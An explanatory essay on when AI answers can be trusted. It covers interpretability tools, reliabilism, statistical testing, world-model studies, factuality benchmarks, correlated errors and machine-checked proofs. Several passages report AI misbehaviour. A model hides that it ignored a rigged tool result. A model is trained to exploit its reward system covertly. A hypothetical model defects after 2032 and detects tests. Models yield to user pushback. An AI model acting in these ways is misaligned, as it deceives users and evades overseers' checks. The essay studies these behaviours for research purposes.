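Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same descriptions of the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common but usually fitted the text's general subject. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

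The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved. A better reconstruction score therefore doesn't mean a given sentence in the description is more likely to be true. Removing a true claim generally harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference varied too much to show reliably whether a single claim was true.

Claims about what the model was thinking are harder to check than a claim about a white jacket, which anyone can compare with the prompt. The verbalizer's initial training is a reason to be careful with them. It used summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had asked what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". The verbalizer therefore began by imitating one model's guesses about another, and it kept their style throughout. The researchers say this introduces unknown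 biases. Like Claude's account of addition, a description could sound right because it resembles the explanations in the training data.

For this reason, the researchers treat the descriptions as leads to follow up with other methods. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to calculate a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, so a user would assume that the number came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which doesn't depend on the verbalizer, showed the same thing.

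The method has also helped uncover a model's hidden motive. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Without seeing the training data, an automated investigator using the descriptions identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every vector it reads, and the computation this requires limits how widely people can use the method. The method also describes only what a vector contains at one point in the network, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it can't currently reveal the algorithm a model uses. Even a perfect description of a vector taken halfway through the model's calculation of 36 + 59 might mention a number near 92 without explaining how the model reached it.

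## Can a source be trusted without understanding how it works?

Researchers can't explain how a large model produces most of its answers, and the model's own explanation may describe a method it didn't use. People might still be right to rely on the answers. Most of us take aspirin without knowing how it relieves pain, and believe a cardiologist without being able to read the scan. Philosophers have worked out in some detail when this kind of trust is reasonable, mostly for human experts and scientific software.

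### The case for relying on opaque sources

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, notes that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that a person has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for it. This holds even if the person could never carry out, judge or understand the expert's research. He argues that someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, and that if deferring to experts were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

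Hardwig's experts know their own reasons, but the philosopher Alex John London extended the argument to treatments that nobody could explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out its mechanism, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They rely on these drugs because they have seen them work. A convincing explanation can also mislead. Surgeons long defended radical mastectomy because it fitted their theory of how breast cancer spreads, until trials found that less drastic operations kept patients alive just as long. London concluded that proving medical AI accurate matters more than explaining it, and that regulators should limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on.

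Scientists had already met this problem with computer simulations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every element that affects whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person to know them all. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish having access to a process's steps from being able to survey them. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, but reading them at one per second would take about 250 years. A language model's steps are also hard to survey because researchers don't yet know enough of its parts to group the steps, the way a person who understands a processor's circuits can treat each circuit as a single step.

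Durán and Formanek's answer adapts reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is usually right. Alvin Goldman, who developed reliabilism, compared such a process to a good espresso machine: if the machine is reliable, today's good cup makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, which a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't. Applied to language models, the argument goes like this:

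1. People may rely on a source if it is usually right about the matter in hand and they have good reason to think so.
2. They can have that reason without knowing how the source works, as doctors do with lithium.
3. Some language models are usually right about some kinds of question, and tests can establish which.
4. So people may rely on those models for those questions.

The argument depends on what counts as good reason to think a source is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence for simulations, and not all of them apply to language models. Verification checks that a program correctly computes the mathematical model behind it, but nobody has a mathematical model of medicine to check a chatbot against. Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models agree, for example two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of whole populations.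 Agreement between language models is weaker evidence, because they learned from much of the same text. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement weak evidence by itself. The remaining evidence is comparison with the real world and a history of successes and failures. For a language model, both amount to its record on questions that somebody has checked.

### Objections from critics

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and build models they can read. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that uses more than 100 pieces of information to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences does about as well. The short list also lets a defendant spot a typing error that affected the result. Rudin's argument is good when a readable model is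 equally accurate, as it often is for data in tables. Nobody has built a readable model that answers open questions as well as a language model does, so her alternative isn't available for those questions.

Patients have more to go on than a doctor's past answers, even though the doctor's brain is a black box too, as defenders of opaque AI often point out. The doctor has passed examinations, which are informative because human abilities tend to go together. A person who can solve differential equations, for example, also knows whether 9.9 is bigger than 9.11. A careless doctor can lose their licence. Patients also know from their own lives how people go wrong when they are tired, rushed or out of their depth. Doctors make many of their mistakes independently of one another, so a second opinion helps, whereas a hospital chain that uses one model may get the same mistake in every ward.

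None of this requires understanding how a brain works, so it doesn't prove that people must understand a model before trusting it. It does mean that people have to rely more on a model's record than they do on a doctor's. Substitutes for the other safeguards are possible. Courts can hold a company liable, and researchers can learn how models typically fail, such as by inventing birthdays for people who rarely appear in print. But findings about one model may not apply to its replacement, while human brains stay much the same.

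Hardwig's argument also fits experts better than it fits models. He defers to experts because they have carried out a long and systematic inquiry, and he insists that a chain of deference must end with someone who has the evidence. A model that immediately answers that Fermat's Last Theorem is true has probably made no such inquiry. Its user can justify trusting the answer by appealing to the mathematicians whose writing the model learned from, without knowing which of them shaped the answer, or to the model's track record.

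Philosophers who study testimony ask why anyone should take a speaker's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that the speaker could be lying or mistaken. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) applies Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker's distinction between informants, whose word we weigh as testimony, and mere sources of information, such as thermometers. It argues that people treat AI systems as informants about facts but dismiss anything the systems say about their own inner states. For factual answers, it may be safer to treat AI systems like thermometers. People can use a thermometer without judging its sincerity, though its makers have to state the temperature range in which it works.

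*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) keeps the standards for testimony without attributing beliefs or intentions to models. It holds that trustworthy testimony requires competence and responsiveness to the situation and needs of the people who depend on it. Suppose a parent asks for the dose of a medicine and gets the correct adult dose. The answer might earn full marks on a test of medical knowledge and still harm the parent's child. A record of exam results therefore measures competence much better than it measures responsiveness.

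In 1980 Laurence BonJour challenged reliabilism by imagining a man named Norman who is a reliable clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. Norman's beliefs come from a reliable process, yet it seems irrational for him to hold them. Durán and Formanek avoid this problem by requiring researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods that establish a simulation's reliability, though they admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

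In 1998, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised the problem that the process behind any belief can be described in many ways. When Llama gives a stranger's birthday, the process could be "Llama answering a question", "Llama answering a question about a person" or "Llama answering a question about somebody who hardly appears in its training text". Llama may be right most of the time under the first description and almost never under the last. Somebody therefore has to decide which past answers to count before Llama's record can establish that a new answer is reliable.

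### What a clean record establishes

Suppose testers draw $n$ questions at random from some pool, and the model gets all of them right. If it fails on a share $p$ of the pool, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

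The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, meaning that a model with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise that limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

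A risk below 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable to one person with one question, but for a company that handles a million queries a day, the same clean record is compatible with 1,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one a day, testers would have to check 3 million answers in a row and find every one correct. Even at one failure per million queries, the company has a 63% chance of at least one failure on any given day and a 99.9% chance within a week. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that wide use can make very unlikely outputs certain to occur eventually.

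The rule also assumes the trials are independent. If the 3,000 questions are really 300 questions, each worded ten ways, the limit could be closer to 1 in 100. It assumes, too, that the testers recognise wrong answers and that the company doesn't change the model afterwards.

The most fragile assumption is that users ask the same mixture of questions as the testers did. Say that questions of kind $k$ make up a share $t_k$ of the test pool and $u_k$ of real use, and that the model fails on a share $r_k$ of them. Then

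$$\sum_k u_k r_k\;\le\;\Big(\max_k\frac{u_k}{t_k}\Big)\sum_k t_k r_k$$

The sum on the right is the failure rate that the test limits, and the sum on the left is the rate that users experience, which can be up to $\max_k u_k/t_k$ times as high. Suppose the model always gets one kind of question wrong, and that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 of the test pool. A test of 3,000 questions will contain none of them 74% of the time. If 5% of real queries are of this kind, the ratio is 500 and the model fails 50,000 times a day, although the limit seemed to be 1,000 after a test with no failures. If the test pool contains no questions of this kind, the test result sets no limit on how often users see these failures.

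London's advice to use a system only for tasks on which people have tested it helps keep this ratio near 1. A hospital can follow that advice with a program that reads only one type of scan, but it is much harder to follow with a chatbot, because users choose the questions.

### Taxi routes that fall apart

A model trained on taxi rides shows that a good record in one setting can be a poor guide to performance in another. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained transformers to predict the next turn of a ride from its start, its destination and the turns so far. One model was trained on shortest routes. When it was tested on pairs of start and destination it hadn't seen, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and nearly all of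 its next turns were legal.

Then the researchers introduced detours. At each turn, there was a small chance that they would replace the model's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. When that chance was 1%, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The training routes averaged around 40 turns, so roughly two thirds of rides would have had no detour. It therefore seems that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

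Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain why the ordinary test missed this. The board has 1,000 rows, and players drop discs until it is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore designed a stricter test. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the model should accept the same onward routes after either one. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and a model trained on random wandering, which was much more robust to detours, scored 0.50.

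Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the wandering model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model's internal picture of the city was incoherent.

That conclusion was wrong for the wandering model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside it. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To check that the model used this information, they edited the activations to place the taxi at a neighbouring intersection. The model then chose the correct turn for the new location in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% when they inserted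 random intersections.

The mistakes came from the model losing track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in superposition, so their patterns overlap. When a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the taxi's position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can take over. Such situations made up 0.1% of what the model normally encountered and 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. When Beckmann and colleagues kept adding the correct position signal, success on the hardest detours rose from 63% to 72%. The improvement was modest, so the weak signal probably isn't the only cause.

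The model trained on shortest routes did lack a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections from it to the same standard, and it failed all their detour tests. It was nearly perfect at finding the shortest route but had the worse map of the two, and its performance on ordinary rides didn't reveal this.

### Planets without gravity

A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force that produces such orbits is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$ for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ a distance $r$ apart. To test whether the model had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it further to predict the forces, then searched for the formula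 that best matched its predictions.

Vafa and colleagues got a different wrong force formula from the transformer for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that they had given the true masses, positions and velocities. They concluded that the transformer relied on piecemeal rules of thumb.

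Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so poorly. Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training. Transformers given 100 past positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly, while those given two past positions represented the force almost perfectly.

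A model can predict orbits by fitting an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did, or by calculating forces, as Isaac Newton did. Liu and colleagues found that the ellipse method gave better long-range predictions on ordinary orbits, so a user who only wants those has no reason to prefer a model that calculates forces. But an ellipse-fitting model's record on ordinary orbits doesn't show whether it can be trusted when a second large planet pulls the first one off its ellipse. Someone who knows that the model fits ellipses knows not to trust it in that case.

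### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The Alignment Research Center, where Jacob Hilton works, is trying to calculate how often a model will fail without waiting for failures. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) uses the motivating example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could put false dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies and realise it was being tested. If it did, testers could run any number of trials without seeing a failure and still not learn how the model would behave in 2032.

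In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model fails, using a harmless kind of failure in transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random text of a particular type, such as strings of English words, and counted it as a failure when the model ranked one arbitrarily chosen token first. They ran about 4 billion inputs to find tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would nearly always have found no failures.

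One approach searches for inputs that make failure more likely and then corrects for the search. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of an input and $q(x)$ its probability under the search, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[x\text{ causes failure}]\right]$$

If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common, that input gets a thousandth of the weight in the estimate. Another approach splits the model's final activation vector for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real vectors into more than 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would cause a failure, and it is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

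Both approaches beat plain sampling, but the search did better than the activations, which is awkward for a group that hopes to rely on internals. Hilton replies that a search has to find an input that causes the failure, and some triggers may be practically impossible to find. Suppose three neurons detect three details of a newspaper article, and the model misbehaves only if all three are active. If each is active on 1 input in 1,000, independently of the others, all three are active together on 1 in a billion. In a sample of 100,000 inputs, each neuron would be active about 100 times, but all three would almost certainly never be active together. Someone who had found the connection between them could still estimate the failure rate by multiplying the three rates, without ever seeing a failure.

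Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has concentrated on the simpler goal of beating random sampling on networks with random weights. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that never runs the network. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates from the weights roughly how each layer changes that distribution. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the computation. It also sometimes estimated, to within 30%, the probability of events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with a similar amount of computation.

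Nobody has yet done this for a trained network, let alone a large language model. The method relies on the statistical regularity of random weights, and training replaces some of that regularity with structure the method doesn't track. It also breaks down as networks get deeper, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The center conjectures that a calculation from a network's internals can match or beat any estimate made by sampling, provided something points out the relevant structure. If so, the remaining difficulty is finding that structure. The center's executive director, in *returning to arc*, calls the research "an ambitious bet".

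### What understanding could add

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that people need interpretability as often as they say. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that the term is unclear and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination or deciding whom to believe when an algorithm and an expert disagree. They can often pursue those aims directly. For example, an auditor can check whether a lending model discriminates by comparing its decisions on similar applicants.

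Krishnan's point holds wherever people can collect enough checked answers of the right kind. A bank that can test a model on 100,000 past loans learns little about its error rate from a diagram of the model's circuits. Understanding how a model works matters more for cases the record leaves out, because it can help identify which differences between old and new questions will affect the answer. The taxi models had never been given a forced detour. Their ordinary scores gave no reason to expect trouble with one, but their internal maps did, at least for the model trained on shortest routes.

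A simple detour test would have exposed the same weakness with less effort, but only if someone had thought to test detours. Knowing that a model has a good map isn't enough either. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller wandering model, whose map was about as good as the large one's, lost its place a third as often and did better on detours.

Understanding a model could also help identify individual bad answers, which a track record can't do because it gives only an overall failure rate for each kind of answer. In the large taxi model, the position signal had a median strength of 360 when the model briefly lost its place but still made a legal turn, and 171 in the most severe failures. An operator who knew what the signal meant could in principle monitor it and stop the taxi before a wrong turn, although Beckmann and colleagues didn't build such an alarm.

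## How reliable are the answers, and which of them can be checked?

Chatbot users have no such alarm, so they have to go by a model's record on similar questions or check the answer themselves.

The best-documented part of that record covers short factual questions that a model answers from memory, without searching the web. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test for the company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 original questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and loses nothing by declining, so its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they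 gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the harder version with a net score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right but comes third, with 46. The company publishes two of the figures below for each model, and the rest are calculated from those.

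| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or only partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| "Hallucination rate" | 69% | 11% |
| Share of full answers that were wrong | 24% | 7% |

(Gemini's first three figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to get right, and measures how often it answered them wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. Claude's 69% is a share of those questions, not of all its answers. The last row is the most relevant to a user who has just received an answer.

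Which model is the better source depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude is better if wrong answers do no harm, but Gemini is better once a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, if a wrong answer loses one point, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Someone who wanted answers only when the model was at least 95% sure would set the penalty at 19 points. Both models would then score below zero, which is worse than declining every question, although they might decline more often if they knew the penalty.

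A low hallucination rate isn't enough to recommend a model. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right. Newer models don't always guess less. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points, to 50%.

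A model could score 54 without misleading anyone, by answering 54% of the questions correctly and declining the rest. The questions are also meant to be hard, so models should make fewer mistakes on what most people ask. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless takes the score of 54 as a sign that the best models are far from consistently reliable. Memorisation doesn't seem to be inflating the scores, since 86 models did about equally well on the published questions and the company's private ones. However, some scores combine two models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, the older Opus 4.8 took over on 9% of the questions.

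Models answer questions of this type much more accurately when they can search. On SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI test of short factual questions, GPT-4o got about 38% right from memory in 2024. In March 2025 OpenAI reported 90% for a version that could search the web. Both models are now old, but search still helps because a model can look up a rare fact it hasn't memorised. Its remaining mistakes come from choosing a bad page or misreading the page it found.

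### What a model writes when nobody picks the question

Examiners choose the questions in these tests, but Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, let the models choose their subjects. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia article from memory about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles on the subjects it had linked to, and so on until there were about a million. They split a sample of the articles into single claims, searched for evidence using only the subject's name, and had another model compare each claim with the evidence.

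In a random sample, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The unsettled share rose from 4% for subjects one link away from Vannevar Bush to 43% for those six links away, while the contradicted share never exceeded 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the evidence doesn't cover its knowledge of them.

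That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers. If a model invents a birthday for a little-known official, Wikipedia will usually neither confirm nor contradict it, and models are most likely to invent facts about such people because of how they are trained. Saeed and Razniewski accept elsewhere that an unsettled claim could be either rare knowledge or a plausible hallucination. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.2% to nearly 32%. Some of the unsettled claims are true. For an article on a computational linguistics conference, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims, and other websites supported five of the remaining six.

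### How sure is the model?

An overall error rate doesn't tell a user which answers to double-check. A confidence figure for each answer might, if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports being 80% sure. Suppose that three models give the same ten answers, six of them right, but report different confidence:

| | More confident answers | Less confident answers | Calibration error |
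|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 at 90%, of which 3 are right | 5 at 60%, of which 3 are right | 0.15 |
| Model B | 5 at 80%, of which 4 are right | 5 at 40%, of which 2 are right | 0 |
| Model C | 10 at 60%, of which 6 are right | None | 0 |

The last column is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each group $b$ out of $N$ in total:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

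For Model A this gives 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15. Models B and C are both perfectly calibrated, but only B helps the user decide what to check, because C reports the same confidence for every answer. Ten answers are far too few for a real test. A model that is right 90% of the time would get three or fewer out of five about 8% of the time, so Model A's calibration error might be due to chance.

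When Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in 2024, they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and the models consistently overstated it. They also asked the same questions 100 times and found that the more often a model gave an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. Users can repeat a question themselves to help judge an answer, but this won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

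Rewording a question is a harsher test than repeating it. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that differences in formatting alone, such as spacing and punctuation, could in the extreme case change the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an old and fairly small model, by as much as 76 percentage points on a task. Still, if an answer changes when only the formatting does, the first version deserved little trust.

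Disputing a model's answer is an unreliable way to check it, because models often adopt the user's position whether or not it is right. In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues at Stanford disputed the answers that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models adopted the user's position in 58% of cases. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of all cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%. A user who doesn't already know the right answer can't tell from the change alone which of these has happened.

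### When several models agree

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a second model's agreement is good evidence that an answer is right, using questions that have no right answer. One model made up a concept and wrote a multiple-choice question about it, marking one of the four options as correct. For example, one question asked which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which doesn't exist in physics, and the marked answer was the neutrino and the neutron. Other models then answered the questions without having seen the first model's work.

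Thirteen models from four families, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, wrote 8,840 such questions on 17 subjects. When the models answered them, they picked the intended option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The figure rose to 86% when the model writing the question had first written a paragraph about its invention, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph. The models also refused less often in this case. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered 87% of the questions written after a paragraph and 44% of those written without one.

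Part of this agreement comes from clues in the questions. For example, the intended option was often the longest when the question followed an invented paragraph. The researchers answered 340 of the questions themselves and got 35% of the first kind and 55% of the second right, well above chance but far below the models. This gap between people and models is better evidence of shared habits than the 86% figure. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and the results may not hold for current ones, which may be better at noticing that a concept is fictional.

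Models also share mistakes on questions that do have answers. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them with different designs, so a user can't rule out a mistake just by checking the answer with another company's best model.

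The effect on a majority vote can be large. Take yes-or-no questions, and models that are each right 80% of the time. On a share $c$ of the questions they all give the same answer, right or wrong, because of something they have in common. On the others, their mistakes are independent. If $m$ is the accuracy of the majority with independent mistakes, then

$$\text{accuracy of the majority}=0.8\,c+(1-c)\,m$$

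For three independent models, $m$ is the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are, or 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

| Share of questions answered as one ($c$) | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right | Answer is right when all 3 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 84.8% | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With $c$ at 0.5, adding more models can't raise the majority's accuracy above 90%. The last column matters most to someone who has asked three chatbots and got the same reply from each. The chance that this reply is wrong would be 1.5% if the models were independent, but it is nearly 14% with $c$ at 0.5. The user doesn't know $c$, so can't tell which row applies.

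Saeed and Razniewski found that only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias their models wrote from the same starting point. Models can therefore differ a lot in the subjects they bring up, but their answers to the same question may still not be independent. A model that grades another model may not be independent of it either. In the LLMPEDIA audit, one OpenAI model judged the claims of another. The researchers reduced this risk by giving the judge outside evidence and comparing its verdicts with people's.

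### Proofs that a computer can check

If a model answers that 1,022,117 is 1,009 × 1,013, anyone with a calculator can confirm it without knowing how the model found the factors. A mechanical check can also confirm some answers that are much harder to find.

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical theorems and proofs. A program checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps, definitions and accepted axioms. Users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, but they do have to trust the program, which has a small core that many people have examined.

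On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form $x_i-x_j=b_{ij}$, with arithmetic done as on a clock with a fixed, large number of hours. Even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This implies many limits on how well practical problems can be solved approximately.

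The next day, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas, reported in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the proof so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and called its central construction "alien craziness". Aaronson (2026) reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that Moshkovitz then studied the proof with GPT-6 Astra and other experts, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. In early November she gave a three-hour public lecture on the proof but did not reach the last part of the argument.

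So mathematicians had good reason to accept the theorem weeks before they could explain why it was true. Nobody needed to understand the model, and outsiders couldn't have studied it anyway, because OpenAI hadn't released it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that six weeks later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading those at one line per second would take about 200 days nonstop. With a proof checker, people have to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

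That reading is essential because Lean checks what someone wrote, not what they meant. For example, Lean's counting numbers have no negatives and subtraction stops at zero, so Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. The proof is valid, but it would mislead a person who had ordinary subtraction in mind. A mismatch like this could be much harder to spot in a statement about quantum fields.

OpenAI therefore asked five physicists to assess its proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the formal version, about a million lines long, matched the actual problem, and accepted the result on 10 November. They wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose.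 Most people couldn't have done even the checking that the physicists did, so they have to rely on them.

A Lean certificate also doesn't verify the prose that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof used the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because it equals −1 at $x=0$, where the original expression equals 1. GPT-6 Astra instead used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a proof that Lean accepted. The claim was true, but the argument the model was given was still wrong.

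They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. For one estimate, the paper needs control of four additional derivatives of a function, whereas the closest Lean version needs five, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who cites the theorem can therefore rely on the Lean proof, but anyone who uses the paper's version of that estimate is relying on a step Lean hasn't checked.

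The paper's general result is that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in every mathematical text. This limits how much of the job can be automated, but experts can still compare a particular statement with its translation, as the physicists did.

OpenAI's October release also contained results without Lean proofs. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company soon withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs. This fits what one would expect, though three is a small number. When Aaronson wrote in November about an AI proof of a conjecture he had co-authored, he admitted that he didn't yet understand it. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had read and understood the argument. Relying on those experts is the kind of deference Hardwig defended, and their reading guards against a formal statement that doesn't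 match the intended claim.

### Citations, code and forecasts

Most answers have no formal statement to check. A citation is easy to look up, but the user has to check both that the source exists and that it supports the claim. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an assessment of about 3,000 answers that AI assistants had given to questions about the news. Journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them, such as missing or misleading attributions. A reader who doesn't open the link is still relying on the model alone. Looking up every claim takes time, and at some point it would have been quicker to read the sources in the first place.

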